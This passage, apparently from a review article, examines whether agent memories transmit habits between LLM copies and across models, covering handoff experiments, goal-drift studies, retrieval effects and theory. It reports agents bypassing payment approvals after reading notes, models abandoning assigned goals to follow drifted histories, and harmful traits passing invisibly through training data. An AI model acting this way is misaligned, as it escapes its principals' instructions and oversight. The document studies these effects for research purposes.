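The cleanest test would start several copies with the same weights, the same prompt and empty memories, and let them work separately until their behaviour differed by more than chance. The experimenter would then swap their memory stores and change nothing else. Because the copies would start out identical, no initial difference in persona could have shaped their memories. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full test, although several have completed part of it.

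Takata and colleagues came close to such an exchange in 2024, with ten agents that developed different behaviour on a grid. The software pasted each agent's memory into its prompt as a single passage in square brackets, so exchanging two agents' memories would have meant exchanging two strings. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* argues that nobody can ablate the growth of a personality in studies of this kind, because the agents have no adjustable setting for how strongly they hold on to past behaviour. That seems too pessimistic, since a bracketed passage is easy to remove or replace.

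The OpenLife agents would be harder to use. In the system Masumori and colleagues describe, background processes turn an agent's raw memories into a network of statements, draw general lessons from that network, and help the agent rewrite the files that describe its identity and how it should act. After about ten weeks, the agent sami's main network contained 2,690 items and 10,210 links. Anyone exchanging memories between the two agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have to decide whether to move the network, the self-description or both, and each choice would test something different. The agents also had their own accounts and followings on the open internet, which nobody could restore to an earlier state.

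*The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) uses agents with identical profiles and different pasts. In one example, two versions of a software engineer called Mara have the same age, home state and personality, but one built robots in Seattle and never visited Asia, while the other lived in Kyoto for three years. The test includes questions such as where Mara found the best matcha in Kyoto. An agent given only the shared profile produces the same distribution of answers for both versions. If each answer can be right for only one of m histories, the agent's average accuracy across them cannot exceed 1/m, or 50% for two histories.

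In a pilot with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, agents with only the profile never gave the right answers for both versions of a person, while agents that also had the history did so 87.5% to 100% of the time. This confirms that the difference between two such agents lies in their stored text. But He and Yu wrote the life histories themselves, and the questions test whether an agent knows its own past, so an agent could pass without having picked up any habits from it.

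*Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* (2026) has a different subject but uses a method close to a memory swap. It separates the way a system stores and retrieves memories from the memories themselves, and transplants each from coding tasks to mathematics problems. When agents could read the transplanted memories but not add to them, the memories helped little compared with having none. The largest gains were 15 percentage points for the weaker of two small models and 7 for the stronger. These scores measure how well agents solve problems, and agents that solve the same number can still differ in whether they ask for a review first.

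Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, formally predicts that memory alone could produce roles. He proposes that copies of one model with different memories will develop a stable division of labour once the group is large enough and its tasks are demanding enough, and he suggests measuring this by how varied the agents' roles become. If no such division appeared, it would have to require something else, such as different models. His first experiments, on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, concern voting and communication and do not test the prediction. Even if a division of labour did appear, the experimenter would still have to swap the agents' memories and see whether the roles moved with them.

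Alisch and colleagues may already have the material for a clean test. Their ten runs contain ten copies of each ordinary agent, which share a persona prompt and weights but have different histories. The researchers could give the third run's copy of Leonard the memory of the seventh run's copy and test it on the same 40 tasks, alongside a copy with an empty memory and one with the memory of a Leonard from another run. The copies might answer the tasks so similarly that a transfer index would be meaningless. The agents' choice of partners is a more promising measure, since most lasting pairs formed in only one run. Testing it would require restarting a whole world several times with the exchanged memory in place, because the outcome of a single day with Mary could vary by chance.

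## Handing one model's history to another

Leonard and Jacquelynn ran on the same weights, so swapping their states could only reveal habits on which they differed. A habit that training had given both agents would have appeared in both before and after the swap. Experiments that keep a history and change the model can distinguish habits caused by training from those caused by the text.

Suppose an operator moves the payments agent to another company's model and keeps its notes and past sessions. The old model has been reading its own sessions for months, so its habit of testing changes before committing them could come from its training or from the example set in those sessions. The new model did not write those sessions. If it normally commits changes before testing them, but tests first when given the agent's history, the habit was passed on through the text. If it still commits first,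 the habit probably depended on the old model's training.

### Taking over a shopping trip

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind on 641 sequences of tasks in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. In one set, the agent buys six compatible products under a shared budget, one per session. In a second, each session adds a traveller to a group trip, with requests such as joining another traveller's dinner. In the third, a series of web searches builds up to a hard question.

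The researchers changed the model once, after about 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions. The new model read the full history, including its predecessor's written reasoning, and continued from the same purchases, plans or search results. Each model also completed the sequences alone as a baseline. The three pairs were Qwen3.5-4B with the larger Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-4B with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Qwen3.5-27B with the similarly sized Gemma-4-31B-it. All four models are from 2026.

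The 4B model typed an average of 3.8 words per product search with its own shopping history, and the 27B model typed 8.2. With the other's history, the 4B model typed about 7.9 and the 27B model about 4.5. The table gives the transfer index for this and other behaviours.

| Behaviour while shopping | 4B, own history | 27B, own history | Index for 4B with 27B's history | Index for 27B with 4B's history |
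|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per search | 3.8 | 8.2 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Sessions that repeat an identical search | 8% | 48% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning steps with planning words | 90% | 46% | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Reasoning steps that mention the budget | 46% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Reasoning steps with checking words | 25% | 32% | 0.68 | 0.99 |

The 4B model seems to have copied more than its stronger partner's good habits, since repeating an identical search has no obvious advantage. Transfer also occurred without a gap in ability. Gemma and the 27B model each moved almost 90% of the way to the other's query length.

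The evidence for query length is stronger than the evidence for checking. Choi and colleagues measured checking by counting words such as "verify" and "make sure" in the reasoning, but a model can write "let me verify" without verifying anything. They had an AI model propose the behaviours and kept mainly those that clearly distinguished the two Qwen models, so the list omits most habits the two shared. Some behaviours also moved away from those of the model that supplied the history. With the 4B model's history, DeepSeek's average command grew from 40 to about 49 characters, although the 4B model's own commands averaged only 23.

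### Histories with the same successes

The recipients' results changed along with their manner. With the 27B model's history, the 4B model completed about 35 percentage points more of the remaining shopping sessions than it did with its own, closing most of a gap of nearly 50 points. Across all pairs and tasks, the change in a recipient's score correlated at 0.93 with the difference in ability between donor and recipient.

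The stronger model may have left its successor in a better position just by buying the right products. To check this, the researchers kept only pairs of runs in which the recipient's own history and the inherited one had the same result in every earlier session. The effects became smaller but mostly kept their direction, and the correlation was still 0.91.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that matching the results doesn't make the histories equivalent. If both models bought a wrong product in session two, one may have spent $20 and the other $200, so their successors would start session three with different budgets. Even when both purchases were correct, one model may have written down the remaining budget and the compatibility rules while the other wrote almost nothing. A successor that does better with the fuller record may be using those facts without having adopted any of the earlier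 model's habits. The matched runs are also an unusual sample, because they include only sequences where two models happened to succeed and fail in the same places.

A physics test had the opposite result. DeepSeek solved 44.9% of the remaining problems with its own history and 52.7% with the weaker 4B model's. Where DeepSeek's own history contained an answer that had hit the length limit, switching histories raised its score from 9.5% to 28.6%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 63.4% in the other cases. Choi and colleagues suggest that the inherited history may have interrupted a pattern of overlong answers. There were only 20 physics sequences, so a few problems could account for much of the difference.

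### Raw transcripts and summaries

Choi and colleagues edited the histories in two ways to find out which part mattered. One edit removed the donor's reasoning and kept its actions and their results. The other replaced each session with a summary, always written by Qwen3.5-27B. Both edits made recipients less like their donors. The table shows the transfer index for the 4B model when given the 27B model's shopping history.

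| Behaviour | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per search | 0.94 | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Repeating an identical search | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Planning words | 1.06 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Checking words | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The recipient seems to have followed whatever examples were left in the history. With the donor's reasoning removed, it could still read the donor's searches, and its queries moved almost halfway to the donor's length. The pattern was sharper when the 27B model received the 4B model's history. With the reasoning removed, the 27B model kept its own rate of planning words (an index of 0.00), but its queries still moved 70% of the way to the 4B model's length.

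The indices for summaries are harder to interpret, because both baselines come from runs with full histories. In the web-search tasks, summaries led both models to run several searches at once in roughly 40% of their search turns, up from 2% for the 4B model and 14% for the 27B model. The summarised format caused this increase, and the donor had little effect. But the indices were 2.90 for the 4B model, which would normally mean it moved past its donor's rate, and −2.45 for the 27B model, which would normally mean it moved away from its donor's rate.

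Less transfer did not always mean better work. The scores below are averages over the three kinds of task.

| Donor and recipient | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B to 4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek to 4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |
| 4B to 27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| 4B to DeepSeek | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |

When a strong model handed over to a weak one, either edit roughly halved the score. The weak model may have lost examples of good practice, or it may have lost facts, since the strong model's reasoning included intermediate results and checks of the user's requirements. When a weak model handed over to a strong one, a summary helped, though the strong model still did worse than it would have alone.

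In a later test in the same study, two models took turns, and at each switch from the weak model to the strong one, the researchers summarised only the weak model's sessions and kept the strong model's in full. This worked better than passing on the full history in all 16 settings, and better than summarising both models' sessions in 11. But the gains over summarising both did not reliably coincide with behaviour closer to the strong model's, which suggests that the strong model's full sessions also helped by preserving information.

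These results seem to conflict with those of Liang and colleagues, whose agents usually acted less safely with a short note than with the transcript it summarised. The results probably differ because the notes had different purposes. Liang's agents wrote notes for future sessions and often turned one user's request into a standing rule. Choi's summariser was instructed to let another assistant continue the task, which didn't require mentioning how many words the previous model typed into a search box. Unlike a transcript, a note can pass on a habit only by describing it, but the description may then have a stronger effect than the transcript.

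### The same files with and without the transcript

A recipient in the shopping test inherited both its predecessor's text and its purchases. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) varied the text separately in a coding experiment. One model worked on a software problem for a set number of steps, then another took over the edited files. The second model received the full transcript, a summary or only a message that a previous agent had worked on the task. The table shows the percentage solved among problems still unfinished at the switch.

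| Second model | Working alone from the start | With files and transcript | With files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, after Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Haiku 4.5, after Opus 4.7 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.6 | 81.0 | 75.4 |

Sol scored 16.2 points lower when it took over from the weaker Luna, and removing the transcript recovered 12.2 of those points, so most of the harm came from the transcript. Opus scored 10 points lower when it took over from Haiku, but removing the transcript recovered only 3.2 of them, so most of the harm remained when Opus had only the edited files. Both weaker models gained from the stronger model's files, and gained more when they also had its transcript.

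Ganz and colleagues measured problems solved and cost, but not working style, and ran each problem only once per condition. A recipient without the transcript also had a shorter context, which may have helped it regardless of what the transcript contained. Still, the study independently supports the pattern in Choi's results, with different models and a different kind of work.

### Taking over a fund that had lost its way

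A history can also affect which goal an agent pursues. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated hedge fund and told them to maximise profit. Messages from stakeholders urged the models to favour the environment instead, for instance by warning of polluted groundwater. The researchers measured drift as the share of invested money in stocks that served the wrong goal.

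The study appeared in March 2026. The donor model, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024, and most of the recipients date from 2025. Later generations have since replaced them. When the models worked alone for 30 steps, all the newer ones kept almost exactly to the profit goal, while GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then had each newer model continue one of GPT-4o-mini's drifted runs for ten more steps.

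Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, generally drifted further from the goal. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In a harder version of the test, GPT-4o-mini first had to pursue an environmental goal for 32 steps and then switch to profit. Of the models that took over from it, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

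Some of this drift came from stocks the recipients had inherited. In the harder version, most recipients invested new money for profit but did not sell the inherited environmental stocks, which the measure counted against them. The wording of the instructions also mattered, since GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when its prompt stated that the money it had to invest included the stocks it already held. An agent that takes over someone else's portfolio may be unsure what to do with it, which is a different problem from adopting the previous owner's goal.

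A second simulation supports this reading. Agents in an emergency room had to put insured patients first, while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini recovered. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may explain the difference. An agent can also reorder a whole queue in one step, whereas the fund's new manager has to notice old holdings and sell them.

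In another of their tests, which used no donor, a model managed the fund for profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in its original instructions to minimising emissions, without announcing the change, and let it continue from its own history. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept managing the fund for profit, although the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched.

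This is the closest of these tests to a swap between copies, because the model that reads the history also wrote it. Two of the models followed the record of their past behaviour over their current instructions. A copy of either model given such a record might well ignore its own persona prompt in the same way, though nobody tested that. The standard Gemini 2.5 Flash had followed GPT-4o-mini's bad example but readily abandoned its own, so a model that follows the history in one of these tests may not do so in another.

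### One history, nine readers

All of Menon's recipients continued from the same drifted run, but some recovered and others got worse. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) studied such differences systematically. They had each of nine models write only the final turn of conversations that each of the others had started, with 200 conversations on each of two benchmarks.

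On one benchmark, each turn adds a rule about the form of the answer, such as a required keyword. GPT-5-nano's success rate was 9.6 percentage points higher when it continued conversations begun by GPT-5-mini than when it continued its own, while Gemini 3 Flash's was 6.1 points lower. Both recipients read the same opening turns from GPT-5-mini, so the opposite effects have to come from differences between the recipients.

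Khraishi and colleagues then split each change into parts:

change in score = overall average + donor effect + recipient effect + remainder

The donor effect depends only on which model wrote the text, and the recipient effect only on which model read it. Together they accounted for 70% of the variation on one benchmark and 74% on the other. The correlation between the two benchmarks was about 0.6 for donor effects but only about 0.2 for recipient effects. With nine models these correlations are rough, but they give little reason to think that a model has one fixed level of suggestibility.

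The recipient effect is the average gain or loss from reading other models' text, which is narrower than suggestibility. A model can gain because its own opening turns were poor. The score also partly reflected how well the donor had followed the earlier rules. Most of the individual changes were small. Only about a quarter of the 144 combinations differed from zero at the 95% level, but that is well above the seven or so expected by chance.

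### What the memory holds and how the agent finds it

The recipient models in these studies read the history directly. In a working agent, a separate system often selects which records enter the context, so moving a memory may mean moving the records, the system that selects them, or both.

*Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* transplanted stored contents and also five memory systems, from simple retrieval to stores with several layers. The contents helped little on their own. Moving the system helped with some designs and hurt with others. A gain after a complete transplant therefore doesn't show that the stored experience was useful, because the gain may have come from how the new system searches.

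*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared four memory formats by giving coding agents three records at a time from other kinds of programming task. GPT-5-mini's average success rate was 52.3% without memory, 53.4% with raw commands and their output, 53.8% with extracted workflows, 54.6% with summaries and 56.0% with general lessons.

The lessons mostly helped with procedure. One lesson was to write a few quick tests after a small fix, in addition to any existing ones, and an agent that had failed a repair without memory succeeded with it. Kim and colleagues had a model classify the successes that memory had made possible, and specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of them. Raw commands could do harm, because agents sometimes copied them into projects where they didn't work.

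Raw history gave the worst results here but the best for Choi's weak recipients. Choi's shopping agent needed the details of earlier purchases to continue, whereas a command from an unrelated project is mostly a distraction. The photo agent would therefore probably benefit from the payments agent's rule about testing, but the payments agent's database commands might fail or do damage.

Memories also helped models that hadn't written them. GPT-5-mini averaged 51.5% on three benchmarks with no memory, 51.8% with DeepSeek V3.2's memory, 52.8% with Qwen3-Coder's and 54.3% with its own. DeepSeek also did best with its own memory, while Qwen3-Coder did equally well with its own and GPT-5-mini's. The differences are small, but they suggest that cross-model experiments may understate how useful a memory would be to another copy of the model that wrote it.

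The retrieval method had effects of a similar size. With the same pool of lessons, GPT-5-mini scored 63.0% when the system retrieved records by similarity of meaning and 59.8% when a model chose the three it judged most helpful. It scored 58.4% without memory. These scores are higher than the ones for memories from other models because GPT-5-mini had three attempts at each task.

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) measured how much is lost when an agent writes, retrieves and reads its memory. They tested two small models from 2024 and early 2025, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on facts from 48 invented histories.

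| Reader | With Llama's notes | With Qwen's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% correct | 47.5% correct |
| Qwen | 33.9% correct | 47.2% correct |

Accuracy depended much more on which model wrote the notes than on which model read them. Llama scored almost ten points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own, because Qwen had recorded more of the facts. Rewriting the notes in the reader's style didn't help. When the models stored the facts in a fixed format, swapping the writer changed accuracy by at most about a tenth of a point.

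In a separate test, Goyal and Ray replaced only the software that matches questions to records, keeping the stored text and the readers the same. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 54.5% with a fully rebuilt index, but only to 47.5% when half the records still had their old entries. Similarly, if the experimenter in a swap experiment copies the payments agent's notes and builds a new index for them, the photo agent may retrieve different records than the payments agent would have. The control copy's own notes should therefore go through the same export and reload.

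### What this means for copies of one model

Training determines how strongly a history influences a model's behavior. Two copies of one model share that training, so swapping their histories tests how the text affects that particular model. Another model may respond to the same text differently, so an upgrade could change how much two agents differ even if their memories stay the same. Suppose the payments agent requests review on 80% of changes and the photo agent on 20%, and the rates become 55% and 45% after the operator moves both to a new model. Their files still differ as much as before, but the files influence the new model less. If both rates had instead risen to 90%, the more likely cause would be the new model's training, because it would have produced the same habit with either history.

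To tell these cases apart, an experimenter can test each model with each agent's memory and with no memory. If the payments agent's notes raise the rate of reviews by 30 percentage points in one model and by 5 in the other, the notes transfer the habit, but the size of the effect depends on the model.

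## How remembered text changes the behaviour of a fixed model

A note passes through several steps between the session that produced it and the action it influences, and a habit can persist, weaken or disappear at each step.

### From one failed test run to a habit

Suppose the payments agent runs all its tests together on its first Monday, and one fails because the test database happens to be restarting. This accident can become a habit as follows:

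1. The agent writes a note: "Run the payments tests one at a time. Running them together makes them fail."
2. The harness saves the note in the memory store.
3. On Tuesday a new task involves tests, and the harness selects the note.
4. The harness places the note in the context, ahead of the task.
5. The model reads the note through attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier text.
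6. The model issues a command that runs one test at a time, and every test passes.
7. The agent records that it ran the tests one at a time and that they all passed.

Wednesday's session therefore starts with the note and a record that seems to confirm it. The tests would also have passed if run together, but the agent no longer tries that. The photo agent, whose database didn't restart, still runs all its tests at once.

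In step 5, attention compares the current position in the text with every earlier one and gives each a share of influence. The shares add up to 100%, so a larger share for the note leaves less for the persona prompt, the code and the latest error message. The rest of the layer then processes the resulting mixture.

Deleting the note may not end the habit, because the agent's records still show a long run of successes with separate tests, and the agent may derive the same rule from them again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They compared agents that saved guidance derived from past tasks with agents that used it once and then discarded it. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Llama-4-Scout completed 26.7% of new tasks when it saved its guidance and 54.7% when it discarded it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were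 92.7% and 96.0%.

Saved rules can evidently do harm, but these scores don't show that flawed rules led agents to write more flawed rules. Wang and colleagues' only evidence for that is a statistical association between flawed rules and the rules that agents wrote later. Discarding the guidance doesn't fully remove its influence, because the records of what the agent did while using it remain.

Records can also create a habit without any written rule. An agent might start with two records, one for each method, and in each session pick a past record at random, copy its method and save the result. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. After many sessions, the share of records that use separate tests settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Two initially identical copies would end up 33 percentage points apart on average.

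Small changes to how the agent uses its records can determine whether an early accident fades or becomes permanent. If the agent ignores its records in one session out of ten and tosses a coin instead, both copies eventually drift back to 50%. If it retrieves three records and follows the majority, each copy moves toward always using one method. This simple model is only an illustration, because real agents choose records by relevance and have preferences from training.

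### Information, instructions and examples

Text in memory can influence a model in three ways, and a single entry may combine them.

| How the text acts | In the payments agent's memory | Habits it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| As information | "The test database restarts at nine on Mondays" | Habits that follow from a fact, such as testing later on Mondays |
| As an instruction | "Ask before changing the database" | Habits that someone can put into words |
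| As an example to continue | A transcript with ten careful commits | Habits that nobody has described, such as tone, the order of steps or the length of a search |

Remembered information is less likely than instructions or examples to pass on a general habit. The photo agent could learn when the payments database restarts and have no reason to change its behaviour. An instruction can affect tasks well beyond the one it was written for, as when Liang and colleagues' notes about small coding chores led agents to approve payments without asking. Examples can convey details that no summary mentions, such as the search lengths that Choi and colleagues' agents picked up from full histories.

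Xiong and colleagues observed experience-following, in which agents copy stored outputs more closely when the current task resembles the stored one. The same behaviour appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both stronger than the study's main model. As an agent's memory grows, it contains closer matches to familiar tasks, so a habit that depends on stored examples may strengthen over time on familiar work but have little effect on an unfamiliar task.

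Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents use what their memories contain. They tried four memory systems on nine sets of tasks, damaging either the raw records or the condensed lessons. Replacing the raw records with records of unrelated tasks usually lowered success sharply, while corrupting the lessons often made little difference.

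In one system that stored only lessons, removing them lowered success on all four kinds of web task. But replacing them with irrelevant advice, or even strings of symbols, hardly lowered it. Some of the benefit apparently came from having a block of text in that position, whatever it contained.

This seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, whose short notes had large effects, but the two studies measured different things. Zhao and colleagues mostly scored task success, and an agent that follows a bad lesson may take a different route and still succeed. Zhao's lessons were also general advice on solving tasks, whereas Liang's notes permitted the behaviour that the tests counted.

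### Taking a plan out of the history

Success rates cannot show whether a model is still using a particular piece of text. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked inside the model instead, with a method they call replay pairing. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on 80 ALFWorld tasks and, early in each one, asked it for a step-by-step plan. They then replayed the same actions and observations without the request and the plan. Before each action, they compared the internal states that the model computed from the two histories:

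contrast = 1 − cos(state with the plan, state without it)

A state here is a list of 8,192 numbers. The contrast between two states is 0 if their lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Averaged over 15 layers, it fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

The plan was still in one of the two histories, so the model hadn't lost access to it. By the second action, however, both histories contained an action, its result and some reasoning that the model had written while the plan was in its context. Some of the plan's influence may have passed into that record, as in the loop above. The histories also differed in length, and there was no filler control. The pattern didn't hold in Qwen3-32B, where the contrast grew over time.

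A separate test measured the effect of actually removing text. In one condition, the harness kept the full history. In the others, it kept only the system prompt (the fixed opening instructions) and the four latest messages, sometimes with the plan added back.

| What the model could read | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| Recent messages only | 22.0% |
| Recent messages and the plan | 20.7% |
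| Recent messages and occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

An earlier version of *Plans Don't Persist* (2026) attributed the 34.7-point drop to removing the plan. The revised version rejects that explanation because the harness had also removed old actions and observations, and keeping the plan didn't help. Each condition had 150 runs, but the researchers no longer have the results for individual tasks and give no error margins.

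The agents evidently relied on their history, probably for ordinary details such as which cupboards they had already opened. This complicates reset tests. Deleting one old record may change little because later records already reflect it, and deleting the whole history may change an agent's behaviour simply because it no longer has a record of what it has done in the task.

### Notes as a substitute for learning

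On one view, an agent that depends this heavily on its notes has learned nothing. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare such an agent to someone who writes a lesson in a diary and can use it only by looking it up. They express this as θₜ = θ₀, meaning that the weights after t sessions are the same as at the start. The agent's context-independent competence (what it can do without its notes) therefore stays the same however much it writes.

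This part of the argument follows from the definition of fixed weights. Xu and colleagues add a claim about performance, which needs further assumptions. Suppose a task requires combining concepts in pairs, and there are N possible pairs. The memory holds worked answers for n of them. The agent gets those right and answers the other pairs with an accuracy of at most a. Then:

overall accuracy ≤ n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

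With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the agent's accuracy on pairs without a stored answer is 60% and the target overall is 90%, it needs at least 3,713 stored answers. Training on examples could require far fewer if all the pairs follow a simple rule that the training method can find, because the number needed then depends on the rule's complexity.

The strongest reply is that a fixed model can also find a rule by reading examples, or apply one written in a note. If it answers 95% of new pairs correctly, it has passed the target and the limit no longer applies. Xu and colleagues accept this, and say their performance claim would be false in any field where a fixed model with memory consistently matched an updated model, given the same experience and resources. They have not run that comparison on a leading model, and in the studies they cite, the best method varies by task.

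The habits in memory-swap tests are mostly simple enough to write down, so the performance claim gives little reason to doubt that text can transfer them. The claim about fixed weights matters more here because it extends the weak claim to skills, implying that one copy could do whatever the other has learned to do if it had the same notes and harness. Xu and colleagues count a retrieval policy that learns from experience as a form of lasting adaptation. That would include the algorithm that chose peers for Chu and colleagues' agents.

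### Context as a temporary change of weights

Mathematically, reading a note is closer to changing the weights than the diary comparison suggests. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that context affects a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, in the same way as a particular change to its weights.

Take one layer, where attention passes its result to a table of fixed weights, W. Call that result a without the note and a′ with it. The layer computes Wa without the note and Wa′ with it. It could also reach Wa′ without the note if its weights were W + ΔW, where

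ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), which is exactly what the note added. For example, if W, a and a′ are single numbers instead of tables, with W = 2, a = 1 and a′ = 1.5, the note raises the output from 2 to 3. Raising the weight from 2 to 3 without the note gives the same output. In a ten-layer transformer that the researchers had trained on simple numerical problems, adding the note and changing the weights gave results that agreed to about a millionth.

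*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for the design of Google's Gemma models, and *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the original result to any layer and any position in the text.

The model's real weights stay the same as it reads, and the computer never calculates ΔW. Almost any change in a layer's input has an equivalent change in its weights, so even a page of nonsense has its own ΔW. The value of a differs from token to token, so each token needs a different ΔW, and in general no single permanent change to the weights can exactly replace a note. Dherin and colleagues found a fixed change that came close, but only for a one-layer transformer on simple numerical problems.

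The theorem helps explain why two copies can behave like differently trained models while they read different notes. The equivalent change in weights lasts only while the notes are in the context.

### What a prompt cannot do

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that a suitably built transformer can carry out any computation if it receives the right prompt. Those proofs use a transformer designed for the purpose, whereas an operator has to work with existing weights.

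*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes small datasets that a single-layer transformer with fixed weights cannot learn from any prompt. This limit also applies to written notes, because the paper considers prompts made of arbitrary numbers, and ordinary text is a special case of these.

Yu and colleagues prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers, even if the operator can choose a new text prompt of reasonable length for each set of answers. The intuition comes from counting. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token notes, but two hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10⁶⁰ possible patterns of answers. If each note produces one pattern, most patterns have no ten-token note that produces them.

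A prompt much shorter than the task usually adds little to what the model can do. If the prompt is much longer than the task, the model is likely to give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token, which Yu and colleagues call the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the task avoid both problems. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

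These theorems concern transformers in the abstract, with only small experiments to support them, and an operator can't use them to determine when a particular memory file has become too long. They also allow for short notes having large effects. "Ask before changing the database" describes a simple pattern that most models can already follow. A habit with hundreds of unrelated exceptions would need a much longer note.

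### Hidden traits in harmless-looking text

Training can have effects that nobody would predict from reading the training data, and a memory swap could have effects that nobody would predict from reading the notes. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy developed a preference for owls, although the numbers never mentioned any animal. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way. The effect generally failed when the two models had different starting weights, but copies of one model have the same starting weights.

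Data that passes on a hidden trait through training does not appear to do so through context. When Cloud and colleagues put such data in a model's context as examples, this did not reliably reveal the trait. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar gap for skills, including a secret rule that turns four whole numbers into four others. Models given 8, 32 or 128 worked examples of the rule in a prompt were less accurate than a method that always guesses the average answer. Models that had learned the rule through subliminal training did better than models given any of these prompts.

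Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) report a partial exception in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. Telling the small model Qwen-2.5 7B that it loved the number 23 raised the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%, without any further training. They suggest that training links some numbers to some animals, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Their method worked for 12 of 18 animals, but it relied on an explicit instruction to love a chosen number, which is very different from leaving lists of numbers in a memory file.

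The effect may be fragile even in training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it disappeared when researchers trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of additional weights. Ordinary work records therefore seem unlikely to pass hidden traits between copies. The result with the number 23 is still a reason to test what a recipient does after a swap, since someone reading that prompt would not have thought of cats.

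### Why a transplant may be partial

If the weak claim is true, a complete transplant should give a transfer index of 1. If the index is lower than 1 by more than chance would explain, some part of the input must still differ.

Selective retrieval can make a recipient behave differently from the donor whose memory it received. The harness may load different records for the recipient because its tasks differ or because the experimenter rebuilt the search index. Lossy notes can also cause a difference, because the behaviour of a donor in the middle of a session also depends on a conversation that its notes only summarise.

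The recipient's own instructions may also weaken the effect of the transplanted text, as persona prompts probably did for Alisch and colleagues' agents. The current task weakens it too. Zhao and colleagues estimated how strongly each part of the context influenced Qwen3-32B's output. The agent's latest actions and observations had the most influence in the later layers, while condensed lessons had little influence in any layer.

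Training can also make a model less responsive to what it reads. Notes that greatly changed Sonnet-4.6's behaviour hardly changed Fable-5's, though nobody has established which part of Fable-5's training was responsible. Zhao and colleagues found that damaging either kind of memory changed scores by at most five points on questions that models can answer largely from training. Because two copies of one model share this trait, it also limits how much the donor's notes can change the donor's own behaviour. It can therefore narrow the gap between the copies without necessarily lowering the index.

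An invented example shows how to separate these causes. The table gives the share of database changes for which each agent asks for approval.

| Agent and memory | Asks for approval |
|---|---|
| Payments agent in the middle of a session | 90% |
| Payments agent in a fresh session with its notes | 75% |
| Photo agent with its own notes | 20% |
| Photo agent with the payments agent's notes | 55% |
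| Photo agent with exactly the records that the payments agent's harness loads | 65% |

Measured against the payments agent in mid-session, the index is (55 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 0.5. The photo agent's rate is 35 points below its donor's. The conversation that the notes left out accounts for 15 of these points, and the selection of records accounts for 10. The persona prompt is the most likely cause of the remaining 10. To check, the experimenter can give the photo agent the payments agent's persona prompt as well, which should raise its rate from 65% to 75%. If the rate stays at 65%, the experimenter should look for another difference in what the two agents read, such as a tool description or a repository file.

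## Whether different memories make copies err differently

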